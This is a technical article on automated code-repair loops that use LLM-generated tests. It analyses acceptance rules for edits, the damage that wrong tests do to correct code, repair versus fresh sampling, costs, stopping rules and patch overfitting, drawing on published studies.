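The loop starts with the easy tests because the model is more likely to get them right and the program is more likely to pass them. Once the program passes a test, that test becomes an anchor that every later edit must also pass. If a doubtful test later turns out to be wrong, the loop will have accepted an edit to satisfy it only if the program still passed the anchors. This limits the damage, but such an edit can still break the program on many other inputs because the anchors cover only a few.

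The anchors also aren't all trustworthy. A generated test becomes an anchor as soon as the program passes it, even if both contain the same mistake. For example, the faulty palindrome function would pass the wrong test that pairs 123 with 121, so that test would become an anchor, and the loop would then reject any correct program. The public tests would catch this mistake if they included an input like 123, but they can't catch every mistake. A more cautious version would let only the public tests block an edit.

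If a doubtful test consists only of an input and an expected output, repairing it instead of the program usually means replacing the expected output with whatever the program returns. The test then gives no new information about the program.

AlphaCodium raised GPT-4's success rate on one set of contest problems from 19% to 44% with five submissions per problem. The system also has the model analyse the problem and compare possible solutions before it writes code, so this result doesn't show how much the anchors contributed.

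### Four rules and one edit

Suppose a program passes test 1 and fails tests 2 and 3. An edit reverses all three results, so the new version fails test 1 and passes the other two. The pass rate rises from one third to two thirds, yet the edit broke something. Whether the gate keeps it depends on the rule:

- **Rising total:** keep the edit if it passes more tests than the old version.
- **No broken test:** keep the edit if it passes every test the old version passed, and at least one more.
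- **Anchors:** keep the edit if it passes every anchor and the test under repair.
- **Ties allowed:** keep the edit if it passes at least as many tests as the old version.

The first palindrome patch fixed the test for 123 but broke the one for 120, so the pass rate stayed at one third.

| Rule | Edit that reverses all three results | First palindrome patch |
|---|---|---|
| Rising total | Keep | Reject |
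| No broken test | Reject | Reject |
| Anchors, including the test that broke | Reject | Reject |
| Anchors, not including the test that broke | Keep | Keep |
| Ties allowed | Keep | Keep |

Any edit that breaks no test and fixes at least one also raises the total, so the no-broken-test rule is at least as strict as the rising-total rule. An anchor rule can be stricter or looser than either, depending on how many tests are anchors. With no anchors, it would accept an edit that passes the test under repair and breaks every other test.

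No rule gives the right answer for the reversing edit in every case, because the right answer depends on which tests are correct. If all three are correct, the edit gains two correct results and loses one. That's probably a good trade for a new function that nobody uses yet, but a bad one for a function that other code relies on. If test 1 is wrong, the edit improves the results on all three inputs, but only rules that ignore test 1 or let gains on the other tests outweigh it will accept the edit. If tests 2 and 3 are wrong, the edit only does damage, but a rule that requires a higher total will still accept it.

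The no-broken-test rule also gets harder to satisfy as the suite grows. Suppose each test that the program passes has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The rule then blocks a correct repair 10% of the time with one such test and 65% of the time with ten, because a single wrong test is enough to block the repair. Requiring only that the number of passing tests rise is less sensitive to wrong tests, because a correct repair can break one and still be accepted if it makes two failing tests pass.

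This suggests using different rules for different tests. Trusted tests, such as examples from the specification or tests that a person has checked, should work like anchors, so that an edit can't break any that the old version passed. Generated tests should only count towards the total:

keep *f′* if it passes every trusted test that *f* passes, and *p*(*f′*) > *p*(*f*)

The loop from the earlier section on replacing tests could then carry its generated tests forward without rejecting an edit just because one of them fails. With no trusted tests, the formula reduces to UTDebug's rule.

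Ties are best allowed only during the search, as in TraceCoder. A loop that accepted ties would have kept the first palindrome patch, which was an improvement, but it would also have kept a patch that made the code worse without changing the score. A finer score can sometimes break a tie. When no early candidate passes the tests, Ridnik and colleagues choose the one whose outputs are closest to the expected ones, using the difference between the values when the outputs are numbers. This measure would not have helped here, because both palindrome versions are wrong by ten on two of the three tests.

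### What to do after a rejection

After rejecting an edit, UTDebug tries again. If the test suite stays the same, so do the program and the failing test, and the model gets the same prompt as before. It can propose a different edit only because Prasad and colleagues sample its answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7). At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word, it would probably propose the rejected edit again until the rounds ran out. Someone who sets the temperature to zero to make results reproducible could make the retries useless without noticing.

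The loop could also show the model what has already failed. For each failed attempt on the current problem, TraceCoder stores the repair plan, the code, the error messages and the number of tests passed in what Huang and colleagues call a lesson record. Before writing a new plan, the model has to explain why the earlier ones failed, look for mistakes they share, and propose something different. Removing the record lowered accuracy by 2.3 points with rollback on, but by only 0.1 points with it off.

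Ridnik and colleagues tried something similar in AlphaCodium, with less success. They added the last few failed programs to the prompt, hoping the model would try new approaches, but saw no improvement. Adding the most recent code change didn't help either. They used older models, which may explain part of the difference. But TraceCoder also requires a diagnosis of each failure, while AlphaCodium's test supplied only the failed code, and some evidence suggests that failed code by itself can do harm.

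Verma (2026) tested this in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, using small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and 378 short Python tasks. Each model wrote a program for each task and, if the program failed, had up to eight more tries. The prompts for these tries differed only in what they added to the original task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the end.

| What the model received after a failure | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
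|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the two smaller models, writing a new program without seeing the failed one worked best. For the 7B model, the differences were too small to matter. Verma could detect no benefit from giving the model the details of a failing test instead of only telling it that the program was wrong, even though the test came from the suite used to score the result.

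Verma attributes this to psychological anchoring, or sticking too closely to a first attempt. When the models saw their failed program, 33% to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when they didn't. Asking for a diagnosis reduced the copying, which is consistent with TraceCoder's results, but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as starting again.

The penalty for seeing the failed program was largest for the models with the worst first attempts, with a correlation of 0.96 across six configurations from two model families. Six points can't establish a precise law, but it is plausible that staying close to a program only hurts if the program is bad. A gate might help, since it makes the model start from the best version so far instead of the latest failure, though Verma didn't test that.

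### Repair or start again

A repair loop gets several attempts at a task, which usually works better than one, so researchers have to compare it with the same number of fresh programs to find out whether repair itself helps. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, were among the first to make this comparison carefully. They had Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a number of programs for each task and then repair the ones that failed.

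The gains from repair were modest and depended heavily on the split between new programs and repairs. On a set of contest and interview problems, GPT-4 did 5% better than fresh sampling when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, but 3% worse when it wrote two programs and made ten repairs to each. Starting with more programs makes it more likely that one of them is close to correct.

Olausson and colleagues also found that diagnosis was a weak point. When human programmers explained the bugs in place of GPT-4, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. A stronger model's explanations likewise helped a weaker model repair its code. *Dr. Boot* (2025) similarly found that repair rarely beat writing twice as many programs on short Python tasks. A model can also write all the fresh programs at the same time, but it can start a repair only after a program fails.

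Results for newer models are more favourable to repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models, including Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5, with up to four repairs per problem. Compared with a single attempt, repair raised every model's solve rate, by 5 to 17 percentage points on one benchmark and 16 to 30 on another. Arimbur also compared repair with fresh sampling and found that repair becomes a better use of tokens as models get more capable.

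The models fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors, but only about 45% of the cases where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. Generated tests that pair an input with an output are mainly meant to find wrong answers, so a gated loop will spend much of its time on these harder errors.

Huang and colleagues compared TraceCoder with fresh sampling on tasks that involve writing a whole class (a group of related functions and data). With Gemini 2.5 Flash, TraceCoder solved 82% of the tasks, while sampling 15 fresh programs solved 58% using about as many tokens. Much of that difference may come from the detailed logs rather than from repair itself.

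A stronger model doesn't always do better with repair. *CUDABeaver* (2026) gave seven models five calls each to fix faulty GPU programs. Four did better by repairing one program repeatedly, two did better with repeated sampling, and one did about the same either way. Qwen3.6-Plus gained 9.9 points from repeated repair, while GPT-5.4 lost 5.6. Because the better method varied by model, testing both on a sample of the intended tasks, and again after changing models, would help show which to use.

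Most of these experiments used trusted tests to recognise a correct program. Without them, fresh sampling has the same problem as a gate, because the choice among programs depends on generated tests. Prasad and colleagues also had Qwen2.5 7B write ten programs per task, generated three tests for each program, and picked the program that passed the most tests overall. On one benchmark, this raised the share of correct answers from 81.6% for a single program to 88.0%. A loop that already generates tests can therefore use them to compare fresh programs as well as edits.

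Starting from scratch is also riskier with existing software. In these experiments, the model could throw away a bad program and lose nothing. But a function in a working project may have many correct behaviours that no test covers. A complete rewrite puts all of them at risk, while a small edit usually leaves most of them alone. For existing software, starting again should therefore normally mean asking the model for a new edit of the best version, without mentioning earlier failures.

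### When to stop

The first few repair attempts bring most of the benefit. Arimbur found that two rounds of repair gave 76% to 95% of the total gain from four. Verma found that about half of the gain from eight retries came in the first two, and that there was almost nothing left to gain by the seventh. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) similarly reports that the benefit of each further repair shrank roughly exponentially in 18 models. Restarting at the right moment improved the final results without using more attempts.

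That suggests the loop should start again when another repair is less likely to work than a new attempt. Suppose the first repair works 40% of the time, and the chance halves after each failure. If a new attempt has a 25% chance of being correct, the loop should try one repair and then start again, because a second repair would have only a 20% chance of working. These chances will vary by model and task, but a team can estimate them from its own logs.

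TraceCoder limits the number of attempts (five in the main experiments) and the value of the stagnation counter, a limit Huang and colleagues call patience. Raising either limit improved accuracy in their tests, and the highest patience they tried worked best. This fits with how TraceCoder handles ties, since a loop that explores equally good versions needs time for one of them to lead to a better one.

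But more attempts also give bad edits more chances to pass. If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a bad edit that the gate accepts, the chance of at least one in five attempts is 41%. TraceCoder could allow more rejections because its tests came from the benchmark. With three generated tests, a limit of two or three rejections seems more sensible. The loop should then return the best version and list the tests it still fails.

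### What the loop costs

In UTDebug, generating tests takes nearly all the compute. Each candidate test takes nine model calls, one to propose an input and eight to vote on the output. A suite of three therefore takes at least 27 calls, or 81 if UTDebug uses all nine attempts. An edit takes only one call, and running the programs on three inputs usually takes almost no compute.

| What happens | Suites | Model calls |
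|---|---|---|
| The program passes the first suite | 1 | 27 to 81 |
| The gate rejects three edits and keeps the suite | 1 | 30 to 84 |
| The loop writes a new suite for each of three rounds | 3 | 84 to 246 |

Most runs should be nearer the lower figures. In the earlier voting example, where about five in six candidate tests survived, a suite would take about 33 calls on average. The eight votes may also cost less per call because they share a prompt, which many model providers charge less to reuse. The votes can run at the same time, but the rounds have to run one after another.

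A loop that stops once five votes agree needs as few as 18 calls per suite, because the other three votes can't change the result. UTDebug ignores the output that comes with each proposed input, but counting it as a vote could also save calls.

With a more accurate model, it may be better to use more tests and fewer votes per test. Eight votes made sense for UTDebug's small models, but 2026 models predict outputs much more reliably. With them, the 27 calls needed for three tests with eight votes each could instead produce nine tests with two votes each, and the gate would keep only the tests where both votes agree. Nine tests would also measure progress more finely than three.

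The other systems make fewer model calls because they don't vote. AlphaCodium makes 15 to 20 calls per solution, including the ones that generate its tests. TraceCoder makes three per repair attempt, so about 16 if it uses all five attempts, but its prompts can be long. On the class-writing tasks, it used about 46,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 2,900 for writing the code once. On short functions, it used fewer than 2,000, largely because the first version of the code was usually correct.

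Prasad and colleagues warn that UTDebug would quickly become expensive with the largest models, and they see this as a reason to train small ones to write tests. A loop could also use a small model to write the tests and vote on them, and a large one to make the edits. With three rounds and a new test suite in each, the large model would make only three of the 84 or more calls. This would save money but could make the tests worse.

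## How wrong tests damage correct code, and what the gate can stop

Poor tests do the most harm when the program is already correct. The loop starts a repair whenever a test fails, so a single wrong test makes it edit correct code. A short proof shows which of these edits the gate rejects and which it accepts.

### A correct program and a valid suite

Suppose that *f* is a correct program and every test in the suite is valid. A correct program passes every valid test, so its pass rate *p*(*f*) is 1, the maximum. The gate accepts only edits that raise the pass rate, so it never replaces *f*. UTDebug wouldn't even prompt the model for an edit, because there would be no failing test to include in the prompt.

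If the tests are valid, this guarantee holds however few or weak they are. But the rule has to require a strict improvement, since a rule that accepts ties would accept a faulty edit that passes every test. The program also has to give the same result each time it runs. If a correct program sometimes exceeds the time limit, it can fail a valid test and be replaced by a faster but faulty version.

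### When the gate accepts an edit to correct code

Now suppose that some tests may be wrong, and that the gate replaces the correct program *f* with an edited version *f′*.

1. Because *f′* passes more tests than *f*, there is at least one test (*x*, *y*) that *f′* passes and *f* fails.
2. A correct program passes every valid test, so this test isn't valid.
3. If the specification allows the input *x* and there is only one right answer for it, *f* returns that answer, and *y* is something else.
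4. Since *f′* passes the test, it returns *y*, so it is wrong on *x*.

Under the conditions in step 3, every edit that the gate accepts makes the correct program incorrect, with two harmless exceptions. If the specification forbids the input, *f′* may still be right on every allowed input. If the input has several right answers, *f′* may return a different one, such as another equally short route.

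The same reasoning shows what the gate can stop. Leaving those exceptions aside, a correct program passes all the valid tests and fails all the wrong ones. An edit can only gain by satisfying wrong tests and lose by breaking valid ones, so the gate accepts it when

wrong tests newly passed > valid tests newly failed

The table compares two edits to the correct palindrome function. The test suite has two valid tests and one wrong test, which pairs 123 with 121, and both edits satisfy the wrong one.

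| Version | 120 → 121 | 240 → 242 | 123 → 121 (wrong) | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | pass | pass | fail | |
| Edit that restores the original faulty function | pass | fail | pass | Reject |
| Edit that counts down unless the number is a multiple of ten | pass | pass | pass | Keep |

The gate rejects the first edit because it breaks a valid test. It accepts the second, which gives the wrong answer for 810 of the 900 three-digit numbers. A stricter rule that forbids breaking any test wouldn't stop the second edit, which breaks none. The stricter rule would stop an edit that satisfies two wrong tests but breaks one valid test, which the rising-total rule accepts.

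So the gate stops harmful edits that don't improve the test results, but not those that pass a wrong test without failing others. The loop encourages the second kind because it shows the model a failing test and its expected output. When the program is correct, any test it fails is wrong, so the model tries to satisfy a wrong test that also helps decide whether its edit is kept.

### How wrong tests block repairs

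Wrong tests can also protect a bug. When a model proposes a correct program *f′* to replace a faulty program *f*, the correct one fails every wrong test, including any that *f* passed. The gate accepts the repair only when

valid tests that *f* failed > wrong tests that *f* passed

For example, a suite might list 121 as the correct output for 120, 131 for 123, and 141 for 142. The last test is wrong because the correct output is 151. The original faulty function passes the first and last tests, while the correct function passes the first two. Their scores are equal, so the gate rejects the correct function.

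The tests that do this treat a bug as intended behaviour, and models write such tests more often after seeing the faulty code. Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier work on loops that alternate between writing code and tests, in which tests based on faulty code reinforced its flaws in later rounds.

A wrong test and a wrong repair can come from the same misunderstanding. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied three models, including GPT-5, on 832 real Java bugs. In one task, each model wrote a repair and new tests meant to expose the bug. Some tests checked for the wrong behaviour, and others left out a condition needed to trigger the bug. The researchers ran the tests on both the developers' fix and the model's repair, because a test can pass on the model's repair and fail on the real fix. A gate runs the tests only on the model's version, so passing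 such a test looks like success.

Human-written tests can be wrong too, often because the code has changed and the tests haven't. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which broken tests contributed to about a fifth of failures in software systems. A loop that edits code to pass an outdated test may undo a deliberate change.

### A loop without a gate

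In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) measured how wrong tests affect code when nothing filters the edits. They pointed out that some earlier systems had used trusted tests at some stage, so those systems' gains didn't show what a model could achieve with only its own tests.

Four models from 2024 each wrote a program for a task and, separately, ten tests based on the task description. If the program failed any test, the model revised it, and the revision replaced the old program whether or not it was better. The loop ran for up to two rounds. In one version, the model was told only that its program was incorrect. In another, it also saw the input, expected output and actual output of a failed test.

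The table gives the percentage of correct programs on HumanEval+, which has the same 164 tasks as HumanEval but about 80 times as many tests. The last column shows results from the same loop using the benchmark's trusted tests instead of the model's own.

| Model | First program | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, with details | Trusted tests, with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 92.1 |
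| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 84.1 |

All four models did worse after repairing their code with their own tests and better after repairing it with trusted tests, so their ability to repair code was not the main problem. The scores in the trusted column are probably somewhat inflated because those tests came from the same benchmark that scored the programs, but that can't explain why scores fell in the other two columns.

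When Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised its programs using its own tests and detailed feedback, the number of correct programs fell from 146 to 130. The net loss of 16 is the number of programs it broke minus the number it fixed. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows how to bound both numbers from totals like these. At the start, 18 programs were incorrect, so it can have fixed at most 18. It must therefore have broken between 16 and 34, or 11% to 23% of the initially correct programs.

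For example, one HumanEval task is to find the last position in a list where an item is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o wrote a correct function, but one of its tests expected 1 where the right answer was 4. When given the test failure, GPT-4o reinterpreted the task and broke the function.

A gate might not have prevented this. Suppose the new version returned the first such position instead of the last. Both versions would return the same result for any list with only one drop, so if the other tests used only such lists, the edit would break none of them. It would also pass the wrong test, so the gate would keep it. Chen and colleagues didn't run a gated version, so we can't tell from their results how many of the damaging edits a gate would have rejected.

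### Why most alarms were false

On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's test inputs were valid and 89.8% of its expected outputs were correct. But a single wrong expected output makes a correct program fail the suite, and only 59.2% of the suites were entirely correct.

If each of the ten outputs in a suite had an independent 89.8% chance of being right, only about 34% of suites would have no errors. In fact, 59% had none, so the errors must cluster on certain problems. Suites averaged about one wrong output overall, but the 41% with errors averaged about 2.5.

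When wrong tests cluster, more suites have none, and correct code is safe on those problems. But on the remaining problems, several wrong tests may reflect one misreading, and a single edit can satisfy them all. By the counting rule above, such an edit could break one or even two valid tests and still raise the total. For the same reason, requiring two newly passing tests instead of one would be weaker protection than it sounds.

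These figures also show that false alarms must have been far more common than real ones. GPT-4o's first programs were correct on 92.1% of the problems, according to the original HumanEval tests, and about 41% of the suites contained a wrong output. Even if every incorrect program had been paired with one of those suites, a correct program would still have failed its suite on about 33% of the problems. Real alarms can't have exceeded 7.9%, the share of incorrect programs, so there were at least four false alarms for each real one. With the stricter HumanEval+ score of 87.8%, the ratio is still more than two to one.

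Writing more tests made this slightly worse. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write 10, 15 or 20 tests per problem, and the share of suites with no wrong tests fell from 59.2% to 52.4% to 48.2%. After one round with detailed feedback, accuracy on HumanEval+ was 84.1% with 10 or 15 tests and 83.5% with 20. The extra tests included more unusual inputs, which could have exposed more bugs, but few of the programs had any.

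### Why harder problems sometimes gained

The balance changes when most programs are initially wrong. Chen and colleagues also ran the loop on 450 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new problems. The table shows GPT-4o's results as percentages of all problems at each level.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program correct | 89.3 | 33.1 | 6.0 |
| Real alarm (incorrect program fails) | 8.8 | 64.6 | 91.4 |
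| False alarm (correct program fails) | 56.6 | 28.0 | 6.0 |
| Correct after two rounds, verdict only | 89.9 | 40.0 | 6.9 |
| Correct after two rounds, with details | 87.4 | 38.3 | 8.6 |

GPT-4o's tests were no better on the harder problems. A correct program failed its suite 63% of the time on easy problems, 85% on medium ones and every time on hard ones. But there were fewer correct programs to damage, so a larger share of the alarms was real. (The text of the paper has false alarms outnumbering real ones on medium and hard problems, but its own figure shows the opposite.)

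With only a verdict, GPT-4o's accuracy across all levels rose from 46.0% to 49.1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed at 55.8% and that of the two open models fell. With details, Claude's accuracy on hard problems fell from 16.4% to 8.6%. Programs that start out wrong can't lower accuracy, but a model can easily break a correct solution to a hard problem and then struggle to restore it.

### Keeping the expected output from the model

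Details hurt more than a bare verdict in most of these comparisons. On HumanEval+, the verdict alone lowered Claude's score by 2.4 points, and the details lowered it by 9.7. A verdict can prompt an unnecessary edit, but it doesn't give the model a wrong answer to aim for.

A gated loop could use this by giving the expected output only to the gate and telling the model only that something is wrong. The model would then satisfy a wrong test mainly when it independently made the same mistake again, and many of its other damaging edits would break valid tests. Nobody appears to have tested this combination. Withholding the details would also make feedback less useful when the tests are right. With trusted tests, Claude reached 94.5% when given the details and 92.7% when given only the verdict.

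Chen and colleagues tried a method that doesn't show the model even the test's verdict. It runs the program on a generated input and records the values of the program's variables after each block of code. The model reads this trace and decides whether the program follows the task description. The model never sees an expected output, so a wrong one can't mislead it.

This was safer, but the gains were small. On LiveCodeBench, all four models improved by 0.5 to 1.6 points after two rounds. GPT-4o rose from 76.5% to 79.1% on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks. Claude gained 0.6 points on HumanEval+ after one round but was 1.8 points below its starting score after two, and Llama lost 1.6 points on MBPP+. On medium LiveCodeBench problems, where real bugs were common, GPT-4o reached only 34.9% with traces, compared with 40.0% with the verdict.

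The model could use the trace to propose an edit, and the gate could then accept or reject it based on the test suite. The edit would then depend less on the mistakes in the suite.

### False alarms with a newer model

Better models write better tests, but they also write correct programs more often, so false alarms remain a problem. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several repair methods with GPT-5.2 on 182 LiveCodeBench problems from early 2025. GPT-5.2's first programs were correct on about 114 of them (62.7%).

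One of the methods, ConTested, has the model revise its tests along with the program. On an average of 104.6 problems, it gave feedback on code that was already correct, and after 20 rounds only 55.6% of the programs were correct. Accuracy rose slightly on hard problems, from 34.9% to 37.1%, but fell on medium ones, from 74.2% to 67.6%. This resembles the pattern from 2024. The comparison is a little unfair to ConTested, because the original method had a stronger model or a person help correct the tests.

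But unneeded feedback doesn't always cause damage. Another method, TextGrad, has the model criticise and revise its own work. It gave unneeded feedback on 113.2 problems and still raised accuracy to 69.9%. A capable model can often receive a mistaken complaint without changing the code's behaviour.

ExeCRE cut the number of these problems to 14.0 and reached 72.8%. It gets its expected outputs from simple brute-force programs instead of the model's predictions. The model writes ten such programs, and ExeCRE runs them on about 300 random inputs and estimates how often each is wrong from the pattern of agreement among them. If the best program's reliability score is at least 0.95, ExeCRE uses its outputs as the expected ones. Otherwise, the loop uses only the public tests that came with the problem.

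That last step matters most for a gate, because it lets the loop avoid judging code with a doubtful suite. But of the GPT-5.2 brute-force programs that ExeCRE trusted, 88.5% were correct, so about one in nine was still a source of wrong tests.

### Fixing code blindly, again and again

Some loops have no tests, and the model looks for a bug, edits the code, and looks again. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) studied this with two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5 7B. The starting programs were C++ submissions written by people for 20 contest problems, 40 per problem, some correct and some not. Each round, the model saw only the current code, with no record of earlier edits, and could answer that it found no bug. Hidden tests determined whether each version was correct.

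The repair rate is the chance that one round makes an incorrect program correct, and the damage rate is the chance that it makes a correct program incorrect. The table shows both for Gemini at temperature zero.

| Starting program and type of edit | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one small edit per round | 0.062 | 0.293 |
| Correct, whole file rewritten | 0.040 | 0.165 |
| Incorrect, one small edit per round | 0.023 | 0.261 |
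| Incorrect, whole file rewritten | 0.101 | 0.073 |

The rates cover every round of a run, so the 0.062 in the first row is the rate at which the model fixed programs it had broken. Small edits worked even less often on programs that were faulty from the start. Repairs were more likely than damage only when the model rewrote the whole file of a program that started out incorrect. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that small edits force a model to work with somebody else's approach, which it may misidentify as a bug, while a rewrite lets it use its own approach.

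Many runs ended in a cycle. In one example, Gemini changed the formula for the length of a domain name from *l* − *k* + 1 to *l* − *k*, although its explanation supported *l* − *k* + 1. In the next round, it changed the formula back, with an explanation that criticised the version it was restoring. Since it kept no history, it could repeat these two edits forever. Small edits produced more and longer cycles than rewrites did. Some cycles alternated between correct and incorrect programs, so the result depended on when the loop stopped.

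A gate with a fixed test suite prevents such cycles, even if some of the tests are wrong, because each accepted edit must pass more tests than the version before it. A suite of three tests therefore allows at most three accepted edits. This doesn't hold if the loop writes new tests every round, as UTDebug can.

Making a model less likely to edit doesn't solve the problem. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that tracked whether it treated the code as buggy. When they suppressed this pattern, Qwen stopped editing, which left every correct program intact but repaired none of the incorrect ones. A useful gate has to reject damaging edits much more often than it rejects repairs.

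### How selective the gate has to be

We can calculate how selective from the repair and damage rates. In this calculation, *p* on its own stands for the share of programs that are currently correct, not for a pass rate. Reitich gives an exact formula for one round in which every edit stays:

change in *p* = (1 − *p*) × repair rate − *p* × damage rate

The first term counts the programs that became correct, and the second counts those that became incorrect. When most programs are already correct, more can be damaged than repaired. For the round to help, the repair rate has to be more than 3 times the damage rate at *p* = 0.75, and more than 19 times at *p* = 0.95.

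The formula extends to a gate if we treat every program as either correct or incorrect and ignore the differences between bugs. This two-state extension is a simplification, not a published result. Let *A* be the share of repairs that the gate accepts, and *B* the share of damaging edits that it accepts. A rejected edit leaves the program as it was, so

change in *p* = (1 − *p*) × repair rate × *A* − *p* × damage rate × *B*

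The round helps when this change is positive, which means that

*A* / *B* > (*p* × damage rate) / ((1 − *p*) × repair rate)

With Gemini's rates of 0.062 and 0.293 and *p* = 0.9, the right-hand side is (0.9 × 0.293) / (0.1 × 0.062), or about 43. The gate therefore has to accept repairs at about 43 times the rate at which it accepts damaging edits. If it accepts 90% of repairs, it can accept only about 2% of damaging edits.

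| Programs already correct | Ratio needed with rates 0.062 and 0.293 | Ratio needed with rates 0.101 and 0.073 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 75% | 14 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 43 | 6.5 |
| 95% | 90 | 14 |

A ratio below 1 means the round would help even without a gate. If every test is valid, *B* is zero, and a gate that accepts any repairs at all will help at every level. Wrong tests raise *B* by letting damage through and lower *A* by blocking repairs.

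The figure of 43 is an illustration, and it is pessimistic for a modern loop because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a small model and wasn't shown a failing test. A stronger model with a real example of the bug should repair more code and damage less. The rates also depend on the prompt. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 revised 357 short Python programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when the prompt also contained material written by another model.

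Most loops edit only the programs that fail a test, so *p* should be the share of correct programs among those, not among all programs. In GPT-4o's LiveCodeBench results, the programs that failed their suites included about 6.4 correct ones for every incorrect one on easy problems, but 2.3 incorrect ones for every correct one on medium problems. To break even on the easy problems, an ungated round would need a repair rate 6.4 times the damage rate, while a repair rate less than half the damage rate would be enough on the medium ones.

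A gate can be much better than no gate and still be worse than leaving the code alone. Suppose *p* = 0.9, the repair rate is 0.062, the damage rate is 0.293, and a gate accepts 80% of repairs and 10% of damaging edits. One round would lower the share of correct programs from 90% to 64% without the gate, and to 88% with it.

More rounds would make this worse. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the rates stay constant, accuracy approaches a fixed level wherever it starts:

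long-run share correct = repair rate / (repair rate + damage rate)

For the ungated loop, that level is about 17%. With the gate, the effective rates are 0.0496 and 0.0293, and the level is about 63%. The gated loop would improve a set of programs that starts at 50% correct and slowly worsen one that starts at 90%. Real rates won't stay constant, because the easiest bugs are fixed first and some runs settle into cycles. *MarkovScale* (2026), which uses the same two-state model for repeated attempts at a question, also describes it as a deliberate simplification. Still, a team whose programs are already mostly correct should compare its gated loop with the untouched code as well as with an ungated loop.

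## How code can pass weak tests and still be wrong

When every test is valid, the gate never replaces a correct program. It can still replace a faulty program with a worse one, because an edit can pass every test without meeting the specification. Researchers call this patch overfitting, after the machine learning term for when a model matches its training examples closely but does badly on new ones.

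### A repair that makes the program worse

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues give an example from a beginners' programming course. Students had to write a function that returns the median of three numbers, which is the middle one when they are sorted. Three different numbers can arrive in six orders, and one student's function handled five of them. When the first number was the largest and the second the smallest, it ended without returning an answer.

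GenProg, the search-based repair system from 2009, then repaired the function using six tests. The table shows both versions on one example of each order, and the right answer is always 6.

| Input | Student's function | GenProg's repair | Order appears in the six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 8 | 6 | 6 | yes |
| 2, 8, 6 | 6 | 6 | yes |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 8 (wrong) | no |
| 6, 8, 2 | 6 | 6 | no |
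| 8, 2, 6 | no answer | 6 | yes |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 2 (wrong) | no |

Three of the six tests repeated a number, as in 0, 0, 1, so the tests covered only three of the orders. The student's function passes five tests and the repaired function passes all six, so a gate would keep the edit, even under the rule that forbids breaking any test. But the repaired function is wrong for two orders, one more than the student's.

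All six expected outputs were right, and together the tests ran every branch of a correct solution. With a different random seed, GenProg also found a patch that handles all six orders. Both patches pass the whole suite, so their pass rates don't show which is better.

### What independent checks found

GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real C programs, and two later systems, RSRepair and AE, had similar success. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They first checked whether each patch gave the right outputs on the test suite's inputs. Many didn't, but had passed because some tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. They then examined the remaining patches for correctness and wrote new tests to expose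 the incorrect ones.

| System | Defects tried | Reported as repaired | Right outputs on the suite | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, such as cutting a block of code or returning early from a function. If the failing test runs a feature that no other test needs, deleting the feature can make that test pass without breaking the others. Some deletions removed safety checks and opened security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, and AE also fixed 3 correctly.

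They also added tests that exposed the incorrect patches and ran GenProg again on the same defects. It produced no patches, so the stronger tests blocked the bad edits but did not lead it to correct ones. One possible reason is that the correct repairs lay outside the changes GenProg could make. Another is that most programs started with just one failing test, so a half-finished repair passed no more tests than the original program. A gate that requires a higher pass rate would also reject a half-finished repair in that situation.

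Smith and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale, using 998 faulty versions of six small student programs. Each program had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the assignment and the other mostly generated by a tool from a correct solution. GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) repaired the programs using the instructor's tests, and the researchers scored the results on the generated tests. The median patch from each tool passed every test used for the repair but only 75% of the generated tests. When a program already passed most tests, the tools were about as likely to break behavior checked by the generated tests as to fix it.

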